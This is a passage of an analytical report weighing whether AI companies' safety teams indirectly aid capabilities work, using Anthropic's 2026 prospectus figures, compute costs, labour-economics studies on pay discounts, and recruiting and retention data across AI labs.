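Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a prospectus, the document an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI filed confidentially and has postponed its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, so its accounts are not public.

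Anthropic's largest cost is computing power. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* puts computing and infrastructure at $18.8 billion of the company's $34.5 billion in operating expenses for the first nine months of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of the year, at least 66% of the computing bill went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and at most 27% to serving paying customers. Some of the research is safety research, but the estimate does not list it separately.

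Pay is also high. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of share-based pay in the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, after growing by about 170% in a year. Even if all 5,300 had worked there throughout the first half, share-based pay would average about $400,000 per employee for those six months, before any salary. The true figure is higher because accounting rules let Anthropic leave out one large category of shares until it goes public. The full cost of $1.0 million a year for a safety researcher used in the earlier examples is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

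Growth of 170% means Anthropic had about 2,000 employees in September 2025. If its staff grew throughout the year, the 119 people Glass.ai found in March made up between 2% and 6% of the company.

### Which resource is scarce?

Money saved on a safety researcher's salary matters only if it lets the company do more capabilities work. Anthropic does not seem short of money now. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion since its founding and still has $131 billion. If its managers wanted to spend another $200,000 on capabilities work, they could do so without a safety researcher accepting a lower salary. This resembles Schnure's point about oil companies that had more cash than they wanted to invest, and it suggests that *k* is close to zero for small sums.

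Not all of the cash is spare, however. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About $70 billion is due in the twelve months after September, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more computing power than it has ordered. Over several years, money could become the binding constraint, particularly if revenue fell short of expectations or investors lost interest.

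Computing power is already scarce. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it can serve. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term computing power, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that supply was tight across the industry and that the hourly price of using an AI chip had risen by about 30% during the year. It attributes the shortage mainly to purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

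The short-term purchases show that companies can still buy more computing power despite the shortage, though at a high price. A freed salary would therefore buy some, but very little. Anthropic's computing bill for the first nine months of 2026 averages about $48,000 a minute, so the $200,000 saving in the earlier example would cover about four minutes. This comparison cannot settle whether the saving outweighs the research, because one safety researcher's contribution is also small next to everything a company does.

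The computing power that a safety team uses is a larger cost to the company. Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool for all purposes, so safety experiments take computing time away from other researchers or customers. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar of computing in the second quarter of 2026. At that average, experiments that cost $1.0 million may use capacity worth about $2.0 million to the company. In the earlier example, a $700,000 researcher and a $900,000 replacement each use $1.0 million of computing power. Valuing each person's computing power at $2.0 million raises the break-even offset share from 0.89 to 0.93. If the company had already approved the post, though, the fallback hire would have run similar experiments on the same chips, so the candidate who accepts takes no extra computing power from capabilities work.

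Senior researchers may be scarcer still. Epoch AI recalls that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top AI researchers enormous pay packages and hand-delivered soup to some of them, which suggests that money alone could not produce more such people. The shortage of ordinary engineering labor may be easing, since Anthropic more than doubled its staff in a year and attributes over 90% of the September contributions to its codebase to Claude. A safety hire may therefore add little to capabilities by freeing up a few days of routine programming, but could add a lot by taking work off a leading researcher.

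### The trade in computing power

Computing power is scarce, but a company may still give some to a safety team in exchange for good press. One defender of this exchange argues on a discussion forum that other concessions would hurt the company more. According to this argument, capabilities staff hate it when a safety review delays a release. They mind much less if a safety team takes 5% of the computing power, and less again if the team does good research somewhere out of their way. For the safety researchers, 5% is an enormous amount, so both sides can get something they value more than what they give up.

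Rough arithmetic supports the claim that a company gives up little by devoting 5% of its computing power to safety. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold each year. At that rate, a company that always gives 5% to safety reaches any given level of computing power for capabilities about two weeks later. The lag does not grow from year to year. A single safety review that held back a model for a month would delay that model by more. The calculation leaves out lost sales, which at Anthropic's size could come to billions of dollars a year.

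Critics, who see the arrangement as a cheap way for companies to protect their public image, reply that the conflict it avoids might have reduced the risk. They add that companies tolerate safety teams only while the teams ask for little, and cite OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team as an example. Defenders answer that a trade can help both sides without slowing anything down, provided that the team uses what it gets to do useful research. They say that a team whose research is useless should stop doing it, whoever is paying.

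Both sides may be right about different risks. The safety team should take the computing power if more research on today's models would prevent a disaster. But if the danger comes mainly from releasing or building models too soon, no amount of computing power makes up for giving up the chance to delay them. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus gives the critics some support. He says Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

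The 5% figure is also doubtful for a company with no real interest in safety. In another forum discussion, people considered a reckless company where ten of the thousand researchers cared about the risk. If every researcher got an equal share of the computing power, the ten would have about 1%. Some thought the ten could get 3%, because colleagues would find many of their requests reasonable, such as monitoring how staff use the company's own models. Others thought 0.3% was more likely, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training and the company presumably values it less, or more of the researchers would already be doing it.

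These shares allow an estimate of Anthropic's safety spending. The table annualizes the company's costs for the first nine months of 2026, which gives about $25 billion for computing and $46 billion for all operating expenses. The low case uses the Glass.ai count, the middle case doubles it, and the high case assumes nearly a tenth of the September staff work on safety. The costs per person and shares of computing power are guesses.

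| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 119 | 240 | 500 |
| Yearly cost per person, without computing | $1.0 million | $1.5 million | $2.0 million |
| Share of computing power | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |
| Total yearly cost | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Share of operating expenses | 0.4% | 1.3% | 4.9% |

The high estimate is more than ten times the low one, mostly because nobody outside the company knows how much computing power the safety teams use. In the high estimate, computing accounts for more than half of the cost. Counting staff, as Olson did, would miss that cost.

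### When companies lose safety staff

A company's response to safety staff departures could in principle indicate its offset share, since prompt replacement would suggest a high φ. The best-known cases are at OpenAI, though none of them is a clean test.

In 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later, and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If the promise meant a fifth of the 2023 total, or 20,000 chips, it would have covered 5% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2024 and 1.2% at the end of 2025.

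OpenAI dissolved the team within a year. Both the critics and the defender in the forum argument say that OpenAI broke its promise, although neither says how much computing power the team received. The defender thinks the bad publicity hurt OpenAI far more than the announcement had helped it. He argues that a company acting purely in its own interest would have promised less or kept its word. He attributes the change to the board crisis of November 2023, when the directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and then had to take him back. Three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats.

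The episode shows that money or chips set aside for safety do not always stay there, even after a public promise. It is little evidence about φ, because OpenAI withdrew support at the same time as it lost the researchers. We don't know what it would have spent if Leike had left but its leaders had still wanted the programme. The episode also suggests that a company's offset share can change with its leadership, so an estimate from 2023 might have been useless by 2024.

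Kokotajlo reported how many of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had stayed, but not how many new people had joined. He told Goldman that of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there, only about 16 remained in August 2024. He had left in April, so his numbers for the summer were second-hand. If OpenAI had wanted a fixed amount of this work, it should have replaced the other 14. If it hired seven people to continue the work, φ might be about 0.5, and if it hired none, φ might be near 0.

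Some of the remaining researchers moved to other teams where they could do similar work, which would also make the loss look larger than it was. People resigned partly because they saw OpenAI turning towards products. A company losing interest in a subject will be slow to replace people who leave, even if it would have replaced them promptly a year earlier. That makes φ look lower than it was when the people who left were hired.

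The safety work OpenAI kept is more informative. The company still had people working on the safety of its current models, and in 2024 it set up a safety and security committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. This fits the earlier suggestion that φ is higher for safety work that regulators and the public can see than for research on less familiar dangers. The evidence is only suggestive, because a committee and a board seat cost very little compared with a research team.

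The events of February 2026 are less informative about safety spending. The blog post *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in the same week that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned. The post presents this as part of a pattern of neglect. But a company can close a team and keep all its members on the same projects, or cut a team's staff without closing it. Finding out whether spending on safety fell would require comparing the staff, computing power and projects before and after these events.

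A resignation for reasons unrelated to the company, such as illness or a move abroad, would be a better test because it would not change the company's interest in safety. One could then see whether managers advertised the same post, gave the money to another safety project, or gave it to a capabilities team.

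## Do people accept lower pay from employers they think responsible?

A company's reputation for safety could lower what it has to pay its capabilities staff, who probably outnumber its safety staff many times over. If an engineer turns down better pay elsewhere because she admires the company's safety record, the company saves the difference and can spend it on computing power or another engineer.

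In economics, a compensating differential is the pay that a worker gives up, or demands, because of some other feature of the job. Suppose the engineer has two offers for the same capabilities work. Company B, which has no particular reputation, offers $1,000,000 a year. She would give up as much as $60,000 a year to work at Company A because she thinks it takes safety seriously, so A can hire her for anything above $940,000. If A offers $950,000, she accepts, and A saves $50,000 a year. With 500 engineers like her, A saves $25 million a year. As before, only the share *k* of that money goes to capabilities work, and one safety hire is responsible only for the part of the saving that would disappear without that person.

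A company can save much less than its engineers' feelings about safety suggest. If A needs 500 engineers, but only 300 of them care about safety, and A pays everyone in the same job the same, it has to offer all of them $1,000,000 and saves nothing. Competition can also remove the discount. Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers* describes hypothetical workplaces where men prefer coffee and women prefer tea. As long as the two drinks cost employers the same, even a large difference in taste does not contribute to the gender pay gap. Likewise, if every AI company could cheaply gain a good reputation for safety, none could pay its staff less because of it.

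A good reputation may also attract more applicants, or different ones, without lowering anyone's pay. More applicants help a company only if it is short of acceptable candidates. Different applicants may be better or worse at the work, and if they care more about safety, they may push for caution once hired.

### Lower pay

The most direct evidence that people will work for less comes from very small jobs. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, ran two experiments on websites where people take short jobs. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 434 workers living in the United States named the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a minute of interpreting images. Most of them, chosen at random, had first read a message about the employer's gifts to charity. A random draw then set the payment, and only people who had said they would accept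 that amount could do the work, so they had no reason to overstate their minimum. Those who had read the message asked for 14.0 cents on average and the others for 15.8 cents, a difference of about 11% that was only marginally significant.

The effect came mainly from workers with perfect approval ratings from past employers. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed about 6 cents of that premium. The group that saw no message included only about 23 of these top-rated workers, so this is weak evidence that a company could hire the best people for less.

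The second experiment, on the site Elance, used real data-entry jobs at a start-up. Applicants who read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average among those who did not. There were only 79 bidders, and a few very high bids in the comparison group strongly affect the result. When Burbano excluded extreme bids and adjusted for differences between the workers, the gap fell from $58 to about $30. The message also promised excellent service to customers, so it may have made the company look better run as well as kinder.

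The workers may have asked for less pay out of self-interest, since people working for a stranger online have good reason to care whether the employer is honest. On Mechanical Turk, those who took the charity message as a sign that the employer treats its workers well asked for about 4 cents less than those who did not.

Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, asked 300 people online how environmentally sustainable 95 industries seemed, and matched the answers with official records on Swedish private-sector workers from 2001 to 2017. Their main analysis covers men, because Sweden's military enlistment tests measured men's cognitive and other skills. Men in the most sustainable fifth of industries earned about 8% less than similar men in the same occupation in other industries. The gap was 9.8% for IT specialists, the group in the study closest to AI researchers.

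Krueger and colleagues followed men who moved between industries, to check whether the gap exists only because cleaner industries hire people with weaknesses that the tests miss. The same man earned about 5% less in a sustainable industry. Shorter hours do not seem to explain the gap, since full-time workers in sustainable industries were less likely to work short weeks. Pay rose slightly faster in these industries, but that does not explain the gap either, because men who had been with an employer for more than ten years still earned roughly 4% less.

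Other results in the study give less support to the idea that a responsible image lowers pay. Wages were practically unrelated to how socially responsible people thought an industry was, although high pay may itself make an industry look responsible and so hide a discount. The environmental gap also shrank as pay rose, from 16.3% at the 5th percentile of wages to 3.3% at the 95th. If men at the 95th percentile earned five times as much as men at the 5th, both groups gave up about the same sum of money. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2025), summarizing an earlier version of the study, reported that the gap was especially large for men with high cognitive skills and in white-collar jobs. The two findings are compatible because skill and pay differ, but the finding about pay is more relevant to people who earn millions.

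Stern (2004), *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied postdoctoral biologists, who are more like AI researchers. Stern compared the several job offers that each biologist received and found that offers with more room for science tended to come with lower pay. Comparing pay across companies instead would be misleading, because companies that let their staff do open science may also hire better scientists, who would earn more anywhere. Burbano notes that Sauermann and Roach found that better-qualified scientists would give up more pay for the freedom to publish.

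However, Stern's biologists gave up pay for something in their own work. The closest parallel is the safety researcher in the earlier example, who accepts $700,000 for a $900,000 job because she wants to work on safety. A capabilities researcher who admires her company's safety team still works on capabilities, and Stern's result does not show that she would take a pay cut because the company has that team.

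### More applicants and different applicants

Burbano's workers had already begun to apply when they saw the message, so those experiments could not show whether a good reputation brings in more people. Hedblom, Hickman and List tested this in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019). They set up a real data-entry business and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people replied, and each received an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour. Some of the emails, chosen at random, had four extra sentences saying that certain clients worked for charitable causes and that the business charged them at cost.

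The extra sentences about charity raised the application rate by about 24%. Raising the wage by 36%, from $11 to $15, raised it by about 32%, so the sentences had about three-quarters of the effect of the pay rise.

Hedblom and colleagues then hired 170 of the applicants for ten days to record details such as litter and potholes from street photographs. On alternate days, they notified every worker that the day's client was a charity, whichever email the worker had received. This let them separate the message's effect on a given worker from its effect on who applied. On charity days, people worked faster and took fewer breaks, with no sign of lower accuracy. The people attracted by the charitable email were also faster and more accurate to begin with. The researchers estimate that each unit of this group's work cost about 25% less.

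The experiment fixed wages in advance, so none of that saving came from lower pay. The charitable email attracted people who valued their free time more and would normally want higher hourly pay. If the same is true of AI companies, a safety reputation may attract better capabilities researchers without lowering their pay, and studies that look only for a pay discount would miss this effect.

The benefit also grows with the size of the workforce. Hedblom and colleagues calculate that a company with at least 411 such workers would recover the cost of a $1 million yearly programme, or about $2,400 a worker. A safety team likewise costs the same however many capabilities staff it impresses.

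*Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment, run with Brazil's largest job platform, on companies' environmental, social and governance practices. On average, job seekers preferred companies with better practices, and the preference was strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal people. The researchers then used the results in a model of the whole labour market. In the model, good practices widened the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers, so skilled workers' preference for responsible companies did not lower their pay relative to that of unskilled workers.

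AI researchers are highly educated, which suggests that many of them would respond to a company's responsible image. But some people care much less about this than others, and a company that constantly talks about its principles may put a few of them off. If it replaces an engineer who finds talk of extinction tiresome with an equally good one who admires it, its capabilities work doesn't grow, and the new engineer may be more willing to object to a reckless release.

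### Staff who slack

Workers may also shirk more when their employer is socially responsible. List and Momeni (2020), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 3,000 people and found that 20% more of them shirked their main duty when the employer engaged in social responsibility. Additional tests pointed to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves to behave a little worse. On this account, the workers treated their employer's good deeds as partly their own.

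Other experiments have found the opposite. People in Hedblom and colleagues' experiment worked faster on charity days. *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano, 2019) found that a message about charitable giving made online workers more willing to do extra work, especially those who already cared about helping others. The amount of supervision may explain some of the conflict, since Hedblom and colleagues' software made slacking difficult by stopping pay for anyone who didn't touch the mouse or keyboard for more than two minutes. Together, the experiments do not support a firm prediction about effort.

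Moral licensing might make capabilities researchers at an AI company less careful because they can leave worrying about safety to the safety team. This is speculation, but it would be a harm of visible safety work even if the team attracted no recruits.

### From data entry to AI research

An online worker can learn a lot from one paragraph about an unknown employer. A leading AI researcher usually has friends at several companies and a contract that sets out the pay, so a public statement about safety is less useful as a sign of fair treatment. Such a statement may still matter for promises that are hard to enforce. For example, a researcher who remembers what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team might accept less money from a company she trusts to provide the computing power it promises.

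Safety claims are also rather unlike charitable ones. The charity in these experiments was unrelated to any harm from the employer's own business, whereas an AI company says its product could be dangerous and that it is more careful than its rivals. A chemical company with a good environmental record is a better comparison. Krueger and colleagues tested something close to this using a rating agency's environmental scores, mostly for large listed companies. Workers at the best-rated company in an industry earned 4.1% less than others in the industry, but the difference fell to 1.6% when the researchers followed the same workers over time.

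They also found that pay was 1.5% to 1.9% higher in years when a company received bad press about its environmental, social or governance record. An AI company might face a similar cost when safety researchers resign and publicly criticise it, as Leike did. But the extra pay could instead be bonuses for the work that a scandal creates, so the result is suggestive at best.

The table applies three of the Swedish discounts to 500 capabilities researchers who would otherwise earn $1.0 million each.

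| Finding by Krueger and colleagues | Discount | Saving per researcher | Saving on 500 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT specialists in sustainable industries | 9.8% | $98,000 | $49 million |
| Men at the 95th percentile of wages | 3.3% | $33,000 | $16.5 million |
| Same worker, best-rated company in the industry | 1.6% | $16,000 | $8 million |

The bottom row best matches an AI company's safety reputation, because it compares companies in the same industry and holds the worker constant. Even that figure may be too high for researchers who earn far more than almost anyone in the Swedish data. The results for Burbano's top-rated workers and for the scientists who wanted to publish suggest it may be too low, but the first result depends on a few people and the second concerns the scientists' own work.

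A reputation for safety is less certain to attract capabilities researchers than a reputation for charity. Few people object to an employer that helps poor children, but some engineers think fears about AI are exaggerated, and safety reviews can delay the work they most want to finish. A company might have to pay these engineers more, which would reduce the savings in the table or turn them into a cost.

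The savings would matter little to a company as rich as Anthropic, since even the largest figure in the table is about 0.1% of its yearly operating expenses. A safety reputation could easily add more to capabilities by attracting just one leading researcher who would otherwise have left the field than by lowering everyone else's pay.

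## Has a safety reputation helped AI companies recruit capabilities researchers?

Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of any frontier AI company, and it also recruits and keeps staff unusually well. The reputation may partly explain this, but so may the company's fast growth, popular products and valuable shares. Most of the published figures on hiring and retention also mix capabilities researchers with other staff.

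### Retention and moves between companies

The most quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and keeps a large database of people's careers. It found that 80% of new employees at Anthropic were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, reports that these employees were hired between 2021 and early 2023. SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

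SignalFire used public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may be slow to update. The retention figures cover all employees, and Meta's cover the whole company because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI division separately. SignalFire gives no sample sizes, and Anthropic was small at the time. If it hired 150 people in the period (an invented number), chance could easily move its retention rate by six percentage points either way. Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind therefore means very little, though chance is a less likely explanation for its 13-point lead over OpenAI.

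DeepMind's result suggests that a company can keep nearly 80% of its staff without Anthropic's reputation. But Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reports that DeepMind was enforcing clauses that barred some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, during which they drew their normal salary and did no work. These clauses discourage people from leaving, and a researcher on paid leave may still list DeepMind as an employer on LinkedIn.

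The next edition of the report, SignalFire (2026), has no retention or movement figures for individual AI companies. The best recent data come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It left out managers and sales staff, so its numbers are closer to a measure of capabilities researchers, although they still include safety researchers. Nolan (2026) published the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. The table shows them beside SignalFire's earlier retention figures. The arrivals per departure are for 2025, except DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026.

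| Company | Two-year retention, all staff | Arrivals per departure, research and engineering | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | not reported |

The third column partly reflects growth, because a fast-growing company will have many arrivals per departure even if its staff leave as often as anyone else's. A rough calculation can correct for this. If Anthropic started the year with 100 researchers, grew by 152% and had 22 arrivals per departure, about seven people would leave. With OpenAI's figures, about 21 would leave. This assumes that both companies grew in 2025 at their average rate since 2022. The comparison also favors Anthropic somewhat, because more of its staff are new and people seldom leave a job in the first few months.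 Even so, Anthropic's researchers seem to leave much less often than OpenAI's.

Growth also affects SignalFire's comparison of moves in each direction. If engineers had no preference between companies, the number moving from one to another would depend only on how many people the first employed and how many the second was hiring. With Zeki's growth rates as a stand-in for hiring, moves from OpenAI to Anthropic would outnumber moves the other way by about 1.6 to 1, and moves from DeepMind to Anthropic by 5.6 to 1. SignalFire found ratios of 8 to 1 for OpenAI and nearly 11 to 1 for DeepMind. Growth could explain about half of the imbalance with DeepMind, but much less of the imbalance with OpenAI. If SignalFire's ratios are rates per employee instead of counts, growth explains even less, since Anthropic was the smallest of the three companies.

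OpenAI's engineers seem to have preferred Anthropic, but the figures cannot show why. SignalFire's explanation in the 2025 report was that Anthropic gives researchers autonomy, offers flexible work and makes a model that developers like, with no mention of safety.

SignalFire did emphasise the mission two months later in *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), which it prepared with a head of recruiting at Anthropic. The article is the source of the claim that 88% of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic accept. It gives no figure for any other company, so it is hard to know whether 88% is high. The acceptance rate for sales and similar jobs was higher, at 95%, which suggests that much of Anthropic's appeal had little to do with safety research.

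Anthropic's way of choosing candidates also raises the acceptance rate. It interviews every candidate about values and says it will turn away even top-tier people who don't share its mission, so offers go to people who were already keen to join. Anthropic also loses some good capabilities researchers this way, which critics who make the recruiting claim tend to leave out.

### Meta's offers in 2025

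In the summer of 2025, Meta bid for researchers at several rival companies at the same time, with some offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This made the offers an informal test of how far money could outweigh loyalty.

Low (2026), in *Anthropic's Standoff With Pentagon Has Provided Talent War Advantage*, reprints a Wall Street Journal article by Meghan Bobrowsky on what followed Meta's offers. OpenAI responded with bonuses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company told its staff it would not change their pay: "If you leave, you leave." By his count, Anthropic lost two employees to Meta, while OpenAI lost "several dozen". Jackson reports that Amodei had earlier told a podcast that some staff "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", and that Meta was trying to buy alignment with the mission, which could not be bought.

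This is the company's own account, and Amodei gave the numbers at an investment bank's conference, where he had good reason to make his staff sound loyal. Press reports at the time named two engineers who had left Anthropic for Meta, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that Meta had hired a "few great people" but said that none of OpenAI's best had accepted its offers.

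OpenAI was the larger company, but size alone probably does not explain the difference. If it had three times as many researchers as Anthropic, it would have lost six people at the same rate. Nobody has published how many offers Meta made at each company. If Meta approached 100 people at OpenAI and hired 36, and approached ten at Anthropic and hired two, the acceptance rates were 36% and 20%, which is a much smaller gap than the one in Amodei's numbers.

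Employees at both companies also held shares they could expect to rise in value, so many had a financial as well as a moral reason to refuse Meta. This helps explain why most people at both companies stayed. It explains the difference between the two companies only if Anthropic's staff expected their shares to rise faster, which is plausible for a smaller company but hard to check.

Even if the mission did keep people at Anthropic, the safety team may not have been what they valued. Amodei said that all the co-founders and almost all of the first 20 employees were still there. People who joined so early knew the founders and had heard their reasons for leaving OpenAI. They might have been just as likely to stay if the company had employed half as many safety researchers.

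### What researchers said about their moves

The most discussed moves are often those of safety researchers, which are poor evidence that a safety reputation helps recruit capabilities researchers. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) uses Leike as its main example, and his new job at Anthropic was nearly the same as his old one. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on users in emotional distress, later went to work for him. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) reports a move the other way, in which Dylan Scandinaro left a safety team at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. Safety researchers would be expected to care about how an employer treats safety research, but the harm that critics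 describe depends on capabilities researchers caring about it too.

Anthropic's founders are the clearest example of capabilities researchers who changed employers over safety. Several had helped build GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, and left because they thought OpenAI was rushing to sell products. But Anthropic's reputation for safety could not have attracted them, since the company did not yet exist.

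Max Schwarzer's move from OpenAI to Anthropic is a better test. He was a vice president of research at OpenAI and left for Anthropic in March 2026, a few days after OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon for classified work. In his announcement, quoted in exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026), he said he wanted to return to hands-on research in reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good results. He also wrote that many of the people he most trusted had already gone to Anthropic, and that the company's "talent, research taste and values" had impressed him. Values were among his reasons, but he did not single them out or mention safety.

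Stated reasons like Schwarzer's may understate the effect of a safety reputation. If he joined Anthropic because of friends who had joined because of safety, the reputation helped recruit him even if it didn't matter to him. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that one or two important hires can lead to more. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Nobody has reported that safety was Jumper's reason, but if it was, the reputation could have brought in all three researchers by attracting him.

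Other examples are weaker. Nolan's 2025 article suggests that Anthropic's commitment to safety attracts top engineers and then mentions the former Google researchers Niki Parmar and Neil Houlsby, but it does not give their reasons for joining. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on hardware, left OpenAI after 16 months because she thought it had moved too fast on the contract. She was concerned about surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human approval. Her case shows that a company can lose senior technical staff over ethics, but it is weak evidence about whether a safety team attracts people who build models.

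Most people who sympathise with a rival company do not leave to work for it. Low's reprint reports that 37 employees of OpenAI and DeepMind asked a court to side with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. They publicly supported a competitor while still working for their own employers.

### Pay, products and computing power

According to Axios, top researchers weigh the money, the computing power they would have, the company's chances of leading the field and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. A safety reputation is relevant mainly to the last of these. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan why people had been leaving in 2026. They mentioned large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public, but they did not mention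 safety.

The destinations of people who left DeepMind support the same conclusion. In the year to August 2026, 25% of the departing researchers and engineers went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta attracted nearly as many as Anthropic, though it has no particular reputation for safety. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Anthropic and Mistral AI gained most from DeepMind's falling share of new hires. Mistral is a French company better known for releasing its models openly than for caution.

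Anthropic and OpenAI also recruit from much the same places. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, lists Google, Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks as Anthropic's main sources, and all six are on its list for OpenAI too. OpenAI is not on the list for Anthropic, so the 8 to 1 ratio between the two companies describes a fairly small part of Anthropic's recruiting.

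Washington State University's *The State of the Tech Job Market in 2026* (2026) draws on more than 231,000 practice sessions that job candidates completed on an interview preparation site in the first half of the year. Interest was growing in Anthropic, but also in OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and the weapons company Anduril. These were ordinary technical candidates, few of whom could lead research at a frontier AI company. Working on AI seems to attract these candidates, at least, whether or not the employer talks about AI's dangers.

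Some of the rival explanations are better than others at accounting for Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI in particular:

- Computing power does not explain it, because OpenAI has probably had more for most of the period.
- Product success explains little about why SignalFire's sample joined, since Anthropic hired nearly all of them before it released Claude to the public in March 2023. It could help explain why they stayed.
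- Shares may explain some of it, but OpenAI's staff had shares as well.
- High pay may matter more now than it did in 2025, when Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers.

The likely remaining causes include the company's safety reputation, its values and working culture, friendships among former OpenAI staff, and the turmoil at OpenAI. The safety reputation is closely tied to the other causes. The comparison with OpenAI is the best evidence that a safety reputation helps with recruiting, but DeepMind's similar retention is a reason to doubt that the effect is very large.

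The balance between mission and pay may also have shifted as Anthropic grew. In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported, citing one unnamed source, that Amodei was worried about new staff coming for the money rather than the mission. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* describes the mockery that followed. Gergely Orosz, an engineer who writes about the industry, made the more serious point that Anthropic shouldn't be surprised if people came for the pay, since it reportedly pays more than any other AI company, including OpenAI.

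Anthropic's mission may help it recruit even though it also offers high pay. Without the mission, it might have to pay even more, and The Next Web argues that once every company can offer millions, the mission is the main thing left to distinguish them. But Amodei's reported worry makes sense for a company that has grown so quickly. Anthropic was a small start-up with no product in 2021 and is a famous company with a stock-market listing on the way in 2026, so safety was probably a bigger part of the decision to join in 2021. If so, figures for people hired by early 2023 overstate how much a safety reputation helps recruiting today.

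### OpenAI after its safety staff left

If a good safety reputation attracts capabilities researchers, a damaged one should drive some away. Soon after Leike and others left OpenAI in 2024, Lazzaro suggested that engineers might avoid companies they thought reckless, partly for fear of being blamed if something went wrong. Her prediction was reasonable, but her evidence was mostly about safety researchers.

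The departures of 2024 did not stop OpenAI from hiring. According to Zeki's data, its research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year since 2022, and in 2025 nearly six people joined for each one who left.

It may still have lost some people because of them. An average over several years can hide a few bad months, and even a loss that matters would be small next to such rapid growth. If a company with 1,000 researchers grew by 97% in a year instead of 100%, it would end the year with 30 fewer researchers than it otherwise would have. An outsider could not detect that difference in the totals, but 30 is far more researchers than one safety hire could plausibly attract or drive away.

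OpenAI was also losing people for other reasons. Its former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had hired 20 of its staff for her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, before announcing it in February 2025. A count of all departures from OpenAI after the safety resignations would include these people, though nothing suggests that they left over safety.

### OpenAI's first recruits and Safe Superintelligence

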